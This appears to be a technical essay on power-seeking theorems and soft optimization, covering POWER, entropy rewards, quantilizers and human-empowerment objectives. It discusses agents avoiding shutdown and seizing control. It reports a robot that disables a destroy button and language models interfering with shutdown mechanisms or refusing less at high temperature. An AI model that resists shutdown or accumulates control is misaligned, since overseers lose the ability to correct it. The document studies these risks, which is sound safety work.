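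In Zhang and colleagues' small problem, the episode ends after the second choice whichever state the agent enters, so no later options can make up for having to act precisely. The agent avoids the state where its action determines whether it gains 1 or loses 20, and enters the one where its action has no effect on the outcome. Its one-step empowerment would be log 2 in the first state and zero in the second. An entropy reward can therefore lead an agent to give up control over what happens if it can choose freely among actions that make no difference.

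## How does the soft value relate to the theorems on power-seeking?

An agent that maximizes reward alone gains nothing from having spare actions, but it may still tend to keep its options open, because most goals are easier to achieve with more of them available. Nick Bostrom and other writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find some of the same things useful, including staying switched on. Critics replied that this projects human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the claim of instrumental convergence into theorems about Markov decision processes.

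### Averaging over goals

Their measure, POWER, describes how well an agent could do from a state if we didn't know its goal. Draw a reward function R at random, with one reward for each state, work out what the best policy for R would collect, and average over many draws:

POWER(s) = ((1 − gamma)/gamma) · E_R[ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

V_R(s) is the hard value of s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

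Suppose a robot at a junction can shut down or walk into a hall. The hall opens onto n rooms, and the robot must pick one and stay there forever. Shutdown also has a reward at every later step, which represents how much the robot's goal favours being off. If all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The robot would pick the room with the highest reward, so the hall's POWER is the expected highest of n draws, n/(n+1). Turner and colleagues get 1/2 for a terminal state and 2/3 for a state with two lasting options in a similar graph.

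They also show that reversible moves barely change POWER for an agent that looks far ahead. If two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − gamma, which is close to 0 for such an agent. Large changes in its POWER therefore come from moves it can't undo.

POWER depends on which reward functions are likely. If nearly all the likely ones give shutdown the highest reward, then shutdown has the most POWER. The theorems don't require choosing a distribution because they are based on counting permutations of reward functions.

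### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues define the orbit of a reward function as the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. They say that one action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with another, if in every orbit at least as many members strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, not counting ties. They apply the same definition to distributions over reward functions.

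Suppose the hall has two rooms, and the rewards for shutdown and the rooms are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. In two of the six possible orders, shutdown has the reward of 10. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward shuts down in those two cases and enters the hall in the other four. With n rooms and no ties, the hall is better for n/(n+1) of the permutations, whatever the rewards are. This fraction equals the hall's POWER only because the rewards were uniform. If each reward were 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, a hall with ten rooms would have a POWER of 0.65 instead of 0.91.

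The proof swaps rewards between states. Whenever shutdown is best, exchanging its reward with a room's makes that room best, so every reward function that favours shutdown has at least one partner that doesn't. To extend this to whole futures, Turner and colleagues record how often the agent would visit each state under each policy, with later visits discounted. They then require the futures available after one action to contain a copy of those available after the other, meaning that some set of swaps between states turns every future in the smaller set into one in the larger set.

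If that condition holds, and the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action, then the action with more futures is optimal for most reward functions at any discount factor. It also leads to more POWER under most distributions, as long as the agent can't return to its starting point after taking the other action.

The condition is easier to meet for average reward, where only the states or cycles in which the agent ends up matter. Agents then tend to end up in larger sets of these states or cycles, and tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. A robot may pass through the middle of a room without settling there, but it can't leave shutdown, so for most reward functions it avoids shutting down if there are other places to settle. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, replacing the usual score with arbitrary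 rewards. Running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of lasting outcomes available, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

With discounting, small details of the layout can reverse the result. In the robot's building, the rooms are one step further away than shutdown. Suppose there are two rooms, gamma is 0.9, and the rewards for shutdown, the hall and the two rooms are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0 in some order. Shutting down is then optimal in 7 of the 12 arrangements. If the robot could also stay in the hall forever, the theorem's condition would hold. Shutting down would then be better in five arrangements, entering the hall would be better in five, and the two choices would tie in the remaining two.

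More POWER also doesn't guarantee that an action is optimal for more goals. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn reward functions as gamma approaches 1. A porch in front of the hall would give the same numbers. The porch offers three lasting outcomes, because the robot could stay there forever or go on through the hall to either of the two rooms. But if one of the rooms is best, going through the porch only delays the robot's arrival.

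Random outcomes make the symmetry harder to find, because a permutation of states has to match the probabilities exactly. Suppose one action shuts the robot down with probability 0.7 and otherwise locks it in a cupboard, while the other leads to a hall with ten rooms. No permutation turns a 70–30 lottery into a certain stay in one room, so the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular probabilities are a problem for their condition and leave nearly symmetric cases to future work.

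The tendency can hold even when the theorem doesn't apply. Here, the lottery is better than the hall only if shutdown or the cupboard is better than all ten rooms, which happens in at most one permutation in six. With independent uniform rewards, the hall is better about 96% of the time. But each new environment would need its own argument like this.

### POWER, soft value and empowerment side by side

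The table compares the three measures for the hall. The soft value given is for the case where the rooms are equally good and one action leads to each.

| Number of rooms | POWER, uniform rewards | What entropy adds to the soft value | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 alpha | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.39 alpha | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.30 alpha | 2.30 |

POWER levels off because no room can be worth more than 1, while the other two measures keep growing. The entropy term and empowerment match here only because each room has one door. Extra doors to the same room would raise only the entropy term, as with the ten buttons that opened one door.

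Turner and colleagues argue that POWER suits these problems better than empowerment, which requires an arbitrary horizon. In one of their examples, empowerment keeps changing depending on whether the horizon is odd or even. In another, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, but only one lets the agent choose an intermediate stop and a later destination independently. POWER is higher at that state for most distributions.

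How POWER grows with the number of rooms depends on the assumption that rewards are uniformly distributed. If the rooms' rewards instead followed a Gumbel distribution with scale alpha and a mean of zero, the best of n rooms would be worth alpha · log n on average, which is exactly what entropy adds. The same identity lets random shocks reproduce the soft value. However, Gumbel rewards are unbounded, and the formal definition of POWER requires bounded rewards.

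But the shocks attach to actions, and new ones arrive at every step, whereas POWER uses a reward function over states that is drawn once and stays fixed. For example, suppose one robot must choose between two rooms once, and another can switch between them forever. POWER is 2/3 for both, because a robot with a fixed reward function would go to the better room and stay there. With gamma at 0.9 and no reward, the soft value is 0.69 alpha for the first robot and 6.9 alpha for the second.

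The theorems are about how many goals make it optimal to keep options open, whereas an entropy reward makes an agent value options whatever its goal is. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is worth 1, or enter a hall that leads to ten rooms worth 0.9 each, with no discounting. An agent that maximizes only reward always shuts down, and would do so even if there were a thousand rooms. It is one of the minority of agents whose goals favour shutdown. With an entropy reward and alpha at 0.1, the hall has a soft value of 1.13, and the agent enters it 79% of the time.

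Once we know that a reward maximizer's goal favours shutdown, we learn nothing more about that agent from the count over other goals. But if the agent also receives an entropy reward, we still have to compare the advantage of shutting down with the entropy it would lose.

### Agents that don't optimize perfectly

The theorems on optimal policies don't cover agents that make mistakes or deliberately don't optimize. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many of these agents have the same tendency. They consider any procedure that takes a goal parameter theta, such as a list of utilities, and chooses an outcome from set A with probability p(A|theta) or from set B with probability p(B|theta).

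The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every theta that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. It is retargetable in n ways if n permutations do this, all the permuted parameters are allowed, and different permutations never produce the same parameter.

In that case, every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. The proof is that each parameter that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two parameters share a partner.

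Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man who can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Swapping death's utility with either fruit's gives two permutations, so n is 2. The table shows the results of all six orders for their main examples and for a quantilizer, which ranks the options and picks at random from the top fraction.

| How the agent chooses | Orders that favour a fruit | Ties | Orders that favour death |
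|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann choice, temperature 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Any outcome worth at least 3, at random | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, top two thirds | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Any outcome, at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |

These agents tend to survive even without an entropy reward, because of the number of outcomes that require survival. An agent that tries to do as badly as possible has the same tendency as one that tries to do well, and an agent with no goal survives two thirds of the time.

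The result also covers some agents with an entropy reward. If each action has a certain result and future rewards aren't discounted, such an agent makes a Boltzmann choice among whole paths. This is the same as the choice in the table if exactly one path leads to each outcome.

For quantilizers, the proof assumes that the agent draws from a uniform distribution over the available options. A designer would more likely use a distribution based on ordinary safe behaviour, and the result then doesn't automatically apply. The same is true of KL-regularized agents. If Pac-Man's reference policy picks death 98% of the time and each fruit 1% of the time, then with alpha at 5 he is more likely to die than to eat a fruit under all six permutations of his goal, so none of them retargets him.

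It also matters what the goal parameter applies to. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, and Turner and Tadepalli suppose that all of them except climbing down the ladder lead to death. An agent that scores its first actions without regard to consequences would usually choose one of the four fatal ones, while an agent that chooses among later outcomes would usually climb down. This resembles the difference between counting action labels and counting places.

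An agent must also be capable enough to reach the outcomes. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the game's first room, so changing the reward couldn't retarget it to outcomes elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more thoroughly, could probably be retargeted this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, since a useful method can train agents for many different tasks.

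POWER has the opposite problem, because it assumes perfect play. Under this definition, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some policy picks the winning number. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that averages over the policies an agent could actually find, so that an agent can gain power just by learning.

### Do the counts apply to trained agents?

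Nobody trains an agent by drawing its reward function at random, and a trained agent may not pursue its training reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) respond to both problems in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives the agent some goal, which they represent as a reward function. They consider every goal for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal, and call these the training-compatible goals.

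CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows why there can be more than one. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so going for the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose a trained agent is in an unfamiliar state, from which it can shut down or go on to other unfamiliar states. Training never tested the rewards of these states, so permuting them gives another training-compatible goal. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could revisit forever. If gamma is high enough, any goal that led the agent to shut down before the swap leads it to stay on afterwards. Leaving ties aside, if there are n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when n is nine.

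"High enough" means the agent's expected number of visits to the state, discounted by how late they come, is greater than 1. If the agent needs ten steps to get there and ten more for each return, this number is 0.59 when gamma is 0.9 and 9.6 when gamma is 0.99. So more states count towards n when an agent looks farther ahead.

This argument relies heavily on several assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar list them and ask for research on how likely they are to hold. The agent must end up with a goal chosen at random from the compatible ones, and it must be unable to return to any state it saw in training. The assumption of random choice seems the weakest. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but it extended a simple pattern from training to new levels rather than assigning unrelated rewards to every new position. If agents usually generalize like this, their behaviour near an off switch depends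 on which patterns they learned, and counting all compatible goals is a poor way to predict it.

Rewards must also be zero or positive, and in this model shutdown gives its reward only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let it continue forever. An agent that stays on can therefore collect more reward just by lasting longer. Positive entropy gives it the same kind of advantage. If rewards were negative, lasting longer would reduce the agent's total reward, and the argument for avoiding shutdown would no longer work.

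### Objections from philosophers

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that even if having power would help an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent would rationally pursue it, because pursuing power has downsides and can fail. People often conflate these two claims. For example, being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, yet few try to become one. Gallow also notes, like the economists who model choice aversion, that having more options isn't always better.

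Gallow then asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. He finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its own desires, and choosing acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that these results at best weakly support the view that superintelligent AI would probably lead to catastrophe. The first and third biases can conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow explained that an act followed by more choices is the first step in more of the possible plans, which makes the agent more likely to choose it, but that it also leaves more to chance. He didn't know which effect would be stronger in a given case.

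This conflicts with the theorems less than it seems to. In the robot's building, shutdown is equally likely to be better or worse than any particular room. The hall is still more likely to be better than shutdown, because it leads to several rooms and only one of them has to be better. Whether survival is favoured in a real decision depends on whether staying on gives access to more lasting outcomes than shutdown does, and that has to be shown for each decision.

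Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more general version of the claim. He drops the assumption that goals are sums of rewards over time and lets the agent have any utility function over final outcomes. He represents an agent's position as the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can still bring about. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the first option. If its set of lotteries extends beyond the other's in every direction, the agent chooses the first option with probability 1, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

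Because chance is built into the lotteries, this approach doesn't need matching probabilities. But it does require one option's set of lotteries to contain the other's, and most real choices don't meet this condition because they close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney tries to relax the condition by allowing permutations, as the earlier theorems do, and finds that the option with more power is then at least as likely to be chosen, but not necessarily more likely.

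His counterexample has three outcomes. One option is a single lottery that gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into one of the pair, so the pair has more power by the relaxed definition. But an agent prefers the single lottery if it likes the first outcome better than the second, and one of the pair if it likes the second better, so the two options are equally likely to be preferred. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have chosen the pair anyway. With an entropy reward, it would count as another action, so an agent with no preference among the outcomes would take the option with two lotteries two thirds of the time.

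Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents pursue power by default, but that it may not predict much without information about their goals. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects to inferring human extinction or disempowerment from these results. Agents could tend to keep options open or avoid shutdown without seeking power to a catastrophic degree. He points out that people value money, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they value other things too. He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, but counting undesirable reward functions shows only that designers need to use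 some judgement.

These are fair limits on what the theorems establish, and Turner and colleagues accept some of them. They write that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar partly account for designers' choices, since their agent has at least behaved well in training.

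The objection about designers doesn't apply to the entropy reward, because the designer wrote the bonus into the objective and can calculate its effect without guessing which goal the agent will end up with. But Thorstad also asks whether the threats in these models would survive simple technical fixes. The one from the entropy reward would not, because a designer can remove the preference for open options by leaving entropy out of the values. That fix would not remove the tendency that the theorems describe.

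## Does softer optimization add or remove power-seeking pressure?

Softer optimization might weaken the tendency that the theorems describe, since a soft agent pursues its goal less exactly, but the effect depends on the kind of softness. On average over goals, an entropy reward leaves the tendency unchanged or strengthens it, while the other kinds usually weaken it.

### One choice and six goals

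Suppose an agent can go left, which ends in outcome A, or right, where it then chooses between outcomes B and C. The agent doesn't discount future reward. Its goal gives the three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible goals. An agent that maximizes reward goes right for the four goals in which B or C is worth 10.

The table shows how often each kind of agent goes right at a temperature of 5. Each of the middle three columns covers two goals, because swapping B and C makes no difference.

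| Kind of agent | A is worth 10 | A is worth 5 | A is worth 0 | Average | Average at a very high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | – |
| Entropy reward | 33% | 76% | 91% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Boltzmann choice over hard values | 27% | 73% | 88% | 62.7% | 50% |
| One-step entropy regularization | 22% | 68% | 85% | 58.4% | 50% |
| KL penalty, uniform reference at each step | 20% | 61% | 83% | 54.8% | 50% |

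The soft agents differ only in how much they value getting to choose between B and C. When B is worth 5 and C is worth 0, the choice is worth 6.57 to the agent with an entropy reward. It is worth 5 to the agent that uses hard values, because this agent assumes it will pick B. It is worth 3.66 to the agent with one-step regularization, because this agent expects to make mistakes, and 3.10 to the agent with the KL penalty.

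At a very high temperature, utilities hardly matter. The last three agents then choose between two actions, left and right, and take each half the time. The agent with the entropy reward chooses among three paths and takes each a third of the time. Two of those paths go right, so it goes right two thirds of the time.

Softness lowers the average chance of going right, but raises it for goals that favour A. A reward maximizer with such a goal never goes right, while every soft agent sometimes does. So if a designer has managed to give an agent a goal that favours shutdown, softening the agent makes it less likely to shut down. The average falls only because more of the six goals favour going right.

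### Why the average stays at two thirds

With an entropy reward, the agent reaches each outcome with a probability proportional to exp(utility/alpha). Over the six goals, each utility is assigned to A as often as to B or C, so all three outcomes have the same average probability, one third. Two of them are on the right, so the agent goes right with an average probability of two thirds. This holds at any temperature and for any three utilities. With n outcomes on the right and one on the left, the average probability of going right would be n/(n+1).

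Turner and Tadepalli tabulate the same six assignments for Pac-Man, with death as A and the two fruits as B and C. Their Boltzmann agent, at a temperature of 1, survives at least 99.3% of the time under four assignments and 0.7% of the time under the other two, which again averages two thirds. The table describes a choice made directly among outcomes, so it matches the agent with the entropy reward. An agent that chooses step by step using hard values would give almost the same numbers at this temperature and would differ visibly only at higher ones.

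The symmetry also holds without a Boltzmann rule. In the same paper, the agent that settles for any outcome worth at least 3 and the one that seeks the worst outcome also average two thirds. Any rule that always picks an outcome and depends only on the outcomes' utilities must average two thirds, however weakly it optimizes. This result doesn't apply to the last three agents in the first table, because they choose between left and right before they choose an outcome.

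The paper's retargetability theorem uses the number of goals for which an agent is more likely to go right than left. For the last three agents, that number is four out of six at every temperature, although the gap between the two probabilities shrinks towards zero as the temperature rises. For the agent with an entropy reward, the number rises from four to six once the temperature passes about 10.4. Above that temperature, it usually goes right even when A is its best outcome.

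### Options that last

The average rises above two thirds if the agent keeps making choices after it has gone right. Suppose A ends the process, while B and C are each followed by further steps that offer two equally good actions and no reward. Each of these steps doubles the number of paths on the right.

| Further steps after B or C | Average chance of going right, entropy reward, temperature 5 |
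|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

The other soft agents keep their averages of 62.7%, 58.4% and 54.8% no matter how many steps follow, because having a choice between equally good actions adds nothing to their values.

The temperature matters here because the agent weighs the extra choices against utilities. Ten further steps add 6.93 alpha to each outcome on the right. With alpha at 5, this adds 34.7, which outweighs any difference between the outcomes. With alpha at 1 the average is 95.8%, and with alpha at 0.1 it is back to 66.7%. The temperature made no difference in the earlier calculation, with nine ways to continue and one way to stop, because there was no task reward to weigh against entropy.

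### Can a soft agent carry out a long, exact plan?

Randomness might make an agent harmless, because gaining and keeping control takes many correct steps in a row. An agent that maximizes only entropy is a useful test of this, since it seems the least likely to take those steps consistently.

Let such an agent choose once between two regions. In the first, it has 4 actions at every step forever. The second offers 16 actions at every step forever, but only after n steps with a single available action. All actions in a region are equally good. The two values are

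first region: alpha · log 4 / (1 − gamma)

second region: gamma^n · alpha · log 16 / (1 − gamma)

Because log 16 is twice log 4, the second region is worth more as long as gamma^n is above one half. With a discount factor gamma of 0.99, this holds for n up to 68. Alpha multiplies both values, so the limit is the same at any temperature above zero. The limit does depend on gamma. The agent would accept only 6 forced steps with gamma at 0.9, but 692 with gamma at 0.999.

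The preference is also strong over most of this range. With 60 forced steps ahead, the agent picks the region with fewer actions only about twice in a million tries. With 68 steps, it still picks the region with more actions 79% of the time, and with 69 steps, slightly less than half the time.

Forced steps require patience but give the agent no chance to choose wrongly. Suppose instead that the way to the larger region is a corridor of 50 steps, with four actions at each step. One action moves the agent forward, and the other three drop it into the smaller region permanently. The agent with the entropy reward fails to reach the end about twice in ten trillion attempts. The starving agent in Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' experiments behaved the same way when it walked straight to its food. An agent with neither the entropy reward nor a task would choose at random and get through once in 4⁵⁰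 attempts.

When an agent has a task and chooses actions from a Boltzmann distribution over hard values, its reliability depends on how much value it loses by making a mistake, measured in units of alpha. Suppose every wrong step in the corridor loses the same amount of value.

| Cost of a wrong step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 3 alpha | 0.1% |
| 5 alpha | 37% |
| 10 alpha | 99.3% |

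For a plan to remain reliable, the loss from each mistake needs to grow only with the logarithm of the plan's length. A plan of a million steps would succeed 99% of the time if each mistake reduced the agent's return by about 19.5 times the temperature, alpha. Randomness therefore spoils plans whose payoff is modest compared with the temperature. It offers the least protection when the agent stands to gain a great deal, which is when people would most want the plan to fail.

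These calculations assume the agent knows the values of its actions. A trained agent has to estimate them, and its mistakes could ruin a long plan at any temperature.

### When softness helps

The first table contains the simplest argument for softer optimization. If the values don't include entropy, a higher temperature weakens the link between the goal and the behaviour, so the agent is less reliable at whatever the goal requires, including avoiding shutdown. It is also less reliable at its job. Pitis's result that true return never rises with temperature applies to the whole task, so the loss need not be limited to dangerous behaviour.

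How far this helps depends on the actions available. The averages in the table fall to 50% because one of the two first actions leads right. If nine of ten actions kept the agent running, more noise would move its chance of continuing towards 90%. Repetition also matters when a possible result is irreversible. An agent with a 1% chance each day of accepting shutdown has a 97% chance of shutting down within a year, and the same odds apply to an agent with a 1% chance each day of seizing something that people can't take back.

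A reference policy gives the designer more control over which actions the agent's randomness favors. Suppose the reference picks A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. With alpha at 1, the KL-regularized agent still goes right 53% of the time on average over the six goals. This falls to 4% with alpha at 5, and to the reference's 2% at very high temperatures.

If the world is deterministic and rewards are undiscounted, with totals between 0 and R, the agent can make any set of paths at most exp(R/alpha) times as likely as the reference does. In the example, R is 10, so the factor is 7.4 when alpha is 5 and about 22,000 when alpha is 1. The second factor is too large to limit something the reference does 2% of the time. The penalty therefore restrains the agent only if alpha is large compared with what the agent could gain and the reference is safe in the situation at hand. If the reference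 went right 98% of the time, a softer agent would go right more often.

#### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizers. A quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by expected utility and draws from the top fraction q. With q at 0.01, it draws from the best 1% of the distribution.

A quantilizer can raise any option's probability by a factor of at most 1/q. If the base distribution would produce a plan to seize control once in a million times, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 produces one at most once in 10,000 times. This limit holds however much utility the plan has, even if a mistake in the utility function makes it infinite. Under a KL penalty with weight alpha, a plan worth 20 alpha more than the alternatives becomes about 500 million times as likely relative to them, so a badly mistaken reward can outweigh the reference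 distribution.

The limit applies to each draw, so an agent that quantilizes every action separately, with q at 0.1, could make a particular sequence of ten actions ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but requires a base distribution over plans.

With a uniform base distribution over outcomes, a quantilizer still goes right two thirds of the time on average, so the protection has to come from the base distribution. With a base distribution that picks A 98% of the time and q at 0.5, the quantilizer goes right only 2% of the time on average. Lowering q to 0.01 makes it behave exactly like a maximizer, because the best outcome alone fills the top 1%.

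This safety reduces usefulness. When A is worth 0, the quantilizer with q at 0.5 still ends up at A 96% of the time and collects an average of 0.3, although B or C would give it 10. If going right were harmless and exactly what the designer wanted, the agent would be nearly useless. Turner and Tadepalli similarly note that systems people can redirect among actions but not among final outcomes seem less concerning but also less practically useful. A designer can choose a base distribution and q that make the agent useful at ordinary tasks and unlikely to seize control only if those tasks require different behaviour from seizing control, and if the base distribution already contains enough of the useful behaviour.

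### When softness harms

Softer optimization can add power-seeking pressure through the entropy reward. If staying on gives an agent enough lasting options, this reward can outweigh a task reward that favours shutdown. The agent then has a reason to keep control of its future that doesn't come from the task, and correcting the task reward doesn't remove it.

Entropy reward leads an agent to avoid shutdown only if the agent expects to collect more of it by staying on. The agent must also look far enough ahead and have learned that it can affect whether it keeps running. Finally, the temperature must be high enough for entropy to outweigh any task reward for stopping.

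Even then, the pressure may not be towards control in the ordinary sense, because an agent can satisfy an entropy reward in forgiving states, where nothing it does matters. Resources would attract it only if they made more actions acceptable. With a gamma of 0.99, doubling the number of equally good actions at every future step is worth about 69 alpha. That could justify a substantial effort to acquire money or equipment, but each further doubling requires twice as many new actions as the last and adds the same 69 alpha.

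The inference from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources is weak for reward maximizers too. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents who look far ahead tend to seek power by accumulating resources at other agents' expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they suggest this "without extended argument", and that avoiding shutdown would lead to human disempowerment only if agents thought they had to disempower everyone to prevent shutdown. An entropy reward can give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't supply the missing argument, because how the agent would avoid shutdown depends on what its environment makes easy.

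### Softly maximizing human power

A designer could redirect an agent's interest in its own options towards other people's options instead of reducing it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective for a robot that has no task reward and tries to increase what humans can achieve. The robot considers many goals that a person might have and estimates how well the person could reach each one, without trying to learn what anyone wants.

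A goal here is a set of states that the person might want to bring about. For each goal g, the robot estimates the probability V(g) that the person would reach it, given the robot's own behaviour and the person's limited rationality. The person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^zeta

where zeta is greater than 1 and rewards reliability. Someone who can choose among k goals and reach any of them for certain has a power of log₂ k. With zeta at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two separate goals, is worth zero bits, although four goals are possible.

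#### How the measure relates to empowerment

In a single decision by a perfectly rational person, with one goal for each outcome and zeta at 1, W is at least as large as empowerment. For a larger zeta, W is an upper bound on a modified empowerment:

max over p of I(A; S') − (zeta − 1) · H(S'|A)

where p is the person's distribution over actions. The second term penalizes outcomes that remain unpredictable after the person has chosen an action. Heitzig and Potham prove this for one decision and conjecture something similar for sequences of decisions.

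The two measures differ more when people make mistakes. Suppose the robot can offer a person any number of actions, each of which achieves a different goal, and the person makes a Boltzmann choice with temperature tau. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would offer as many actions as possible. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, the best number is about

k = (exp(1/tau) − 1)/(zeta − 1)

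With tau at 1/3 and zeta at 2, the best number of goals is 19. Beyond that, the person picks the wrong action too often for extra goals to be worthwhile. The soft value of an agent with an entropy reward has no such maximum, because the agent's random choices add to it rather than counting as errors.

When combining several people's power, the robot gives extra weight to those with little. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred settings, the robot can't make up for reducing one person from one bit of power to zero by giving more to someone who already has at least one bit.

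#### What is soft about the robot

In the experiment, the robot's Q-values are always negative, and it takes each action with probability proportional to (−Q)^(−5). If one action has twice the expected loss of another, the robot takes it 1/32 as often. This is a Boltzmann choice at temperature 0.2 over the values −log(−Q).

Heitzig and Potham's robot does not always take the best action, so that it can explore and is less likely to drive the world into an extreme state if their measure misses an important aspect of power. When they calculate the robot's values, they average over its future mistakes but add no entropy bonus. In this respect the robot resembles an agent with one-step entropy regularization, and the randomness in its choices gives it no reason to seek options for itself.

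A robot that aims to empower people may still gain power, because having power helps it do so. In one worked example, the robot opens a series of boxes of switches that each control some aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The robot hands over only those switches and moves on to the next box, because handing over switches that nobody can use would waste time. It ends up controlling more of the world than people do, although it didn't seek this control for its own sake.

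They then add switches that would destroy the world. A soft robot presses each available switch with some probability, so having these switches available is dangerous. If boxes contain more and more of them, the robot eventually does better to stop opening boxes. A softer robot reaches this point earlier because it expects to make more mistakes, but it is also more likely to open another box by mistake after that point.

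Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest that the robot could calculate its values as if it were very noisy and then act more precisely. This would keep the caution and remove many of the mistakes, but it would also make the robot better at anything harmful that its measure favoured.

#### Pause buttons and a locked door

In another example, the robot controls whether a human can use a pause button and a destroy button. The calculation assumes that the robot always takes the best action, that gamma is 0.99, and that the human has a 1% chance per step of pressing each available button. With the robot's help, the human can reach the equivalent of 100 goals. The robot disables both buttons only if the human could reach about one goal without its help. It usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would end its help permanently. If the human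 would press the destroy button only 0.1% of the time, the robot enables that button too, provided the human could reach about 92 goals alone.

A robot that values only human power can still refuse to be destroyed. Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to protect its own existence, and they say it isn't clear whether refusing to be destroyed or paused would be undesirable when it increases total human power. People who want a reliable off switch would probably object to such a refusal, since the robot uses its own model of the world to judge how helpful it is.

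Their only experiment placed a robot in a small grid with a human behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour without a task reward. What softness contributed is still unclear, because they didn't compare final temperatures and the grid had no pause button.

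The approach also depends on an accurate model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but false model. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs led them to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham aren't certain that the second phase of their learning algorithm converges, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

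Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the theory a firmer basis by deriving the formula for individual power from a list of axioms, including one that ranks a few reliable options above many unreliable ones. The robot still optimizes softly. They leave tests of the approach and methods for larger problems to a companion paper.

### Direct tests of temperature

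A brief search of preprints found no experiment that varied an agent's temperature and measured whether it avoided shutdown or acquired resources. One may exist, but the arguments on both sides currently rest on calculations and on experiments that measured something else. Krakovna and Kramar's analysis of shutdown, for example, varies the discount factor rather than the temperature.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reviews several tests of shutdown avoidance in language models. In questionnaires from 2023, Perez and colleagues found that models trained more on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. In a 2026 study, some models with access to tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The questionnaire result is at most weak evidence that a stronger KL penalty would reduce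 shutdown avoidance. More training on human feedback usually moves a model further from its reference, but it also changes what the model has learned to say, and a stated preference is weak evidence about what a model would do.

The nearest test of temperature concerns refusals by language models, whose sampling temperature users can set after training. Raising it flattens the next-token probabilities but gives the model no reason to value later choices, so it is closer to adding noise to hard values than to adding an entropy reward. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) took requests that models refused when they always chose the most likely token, and sampled new answers at a temperature of 2. All seven models refused less reliably on all three sets of requests.

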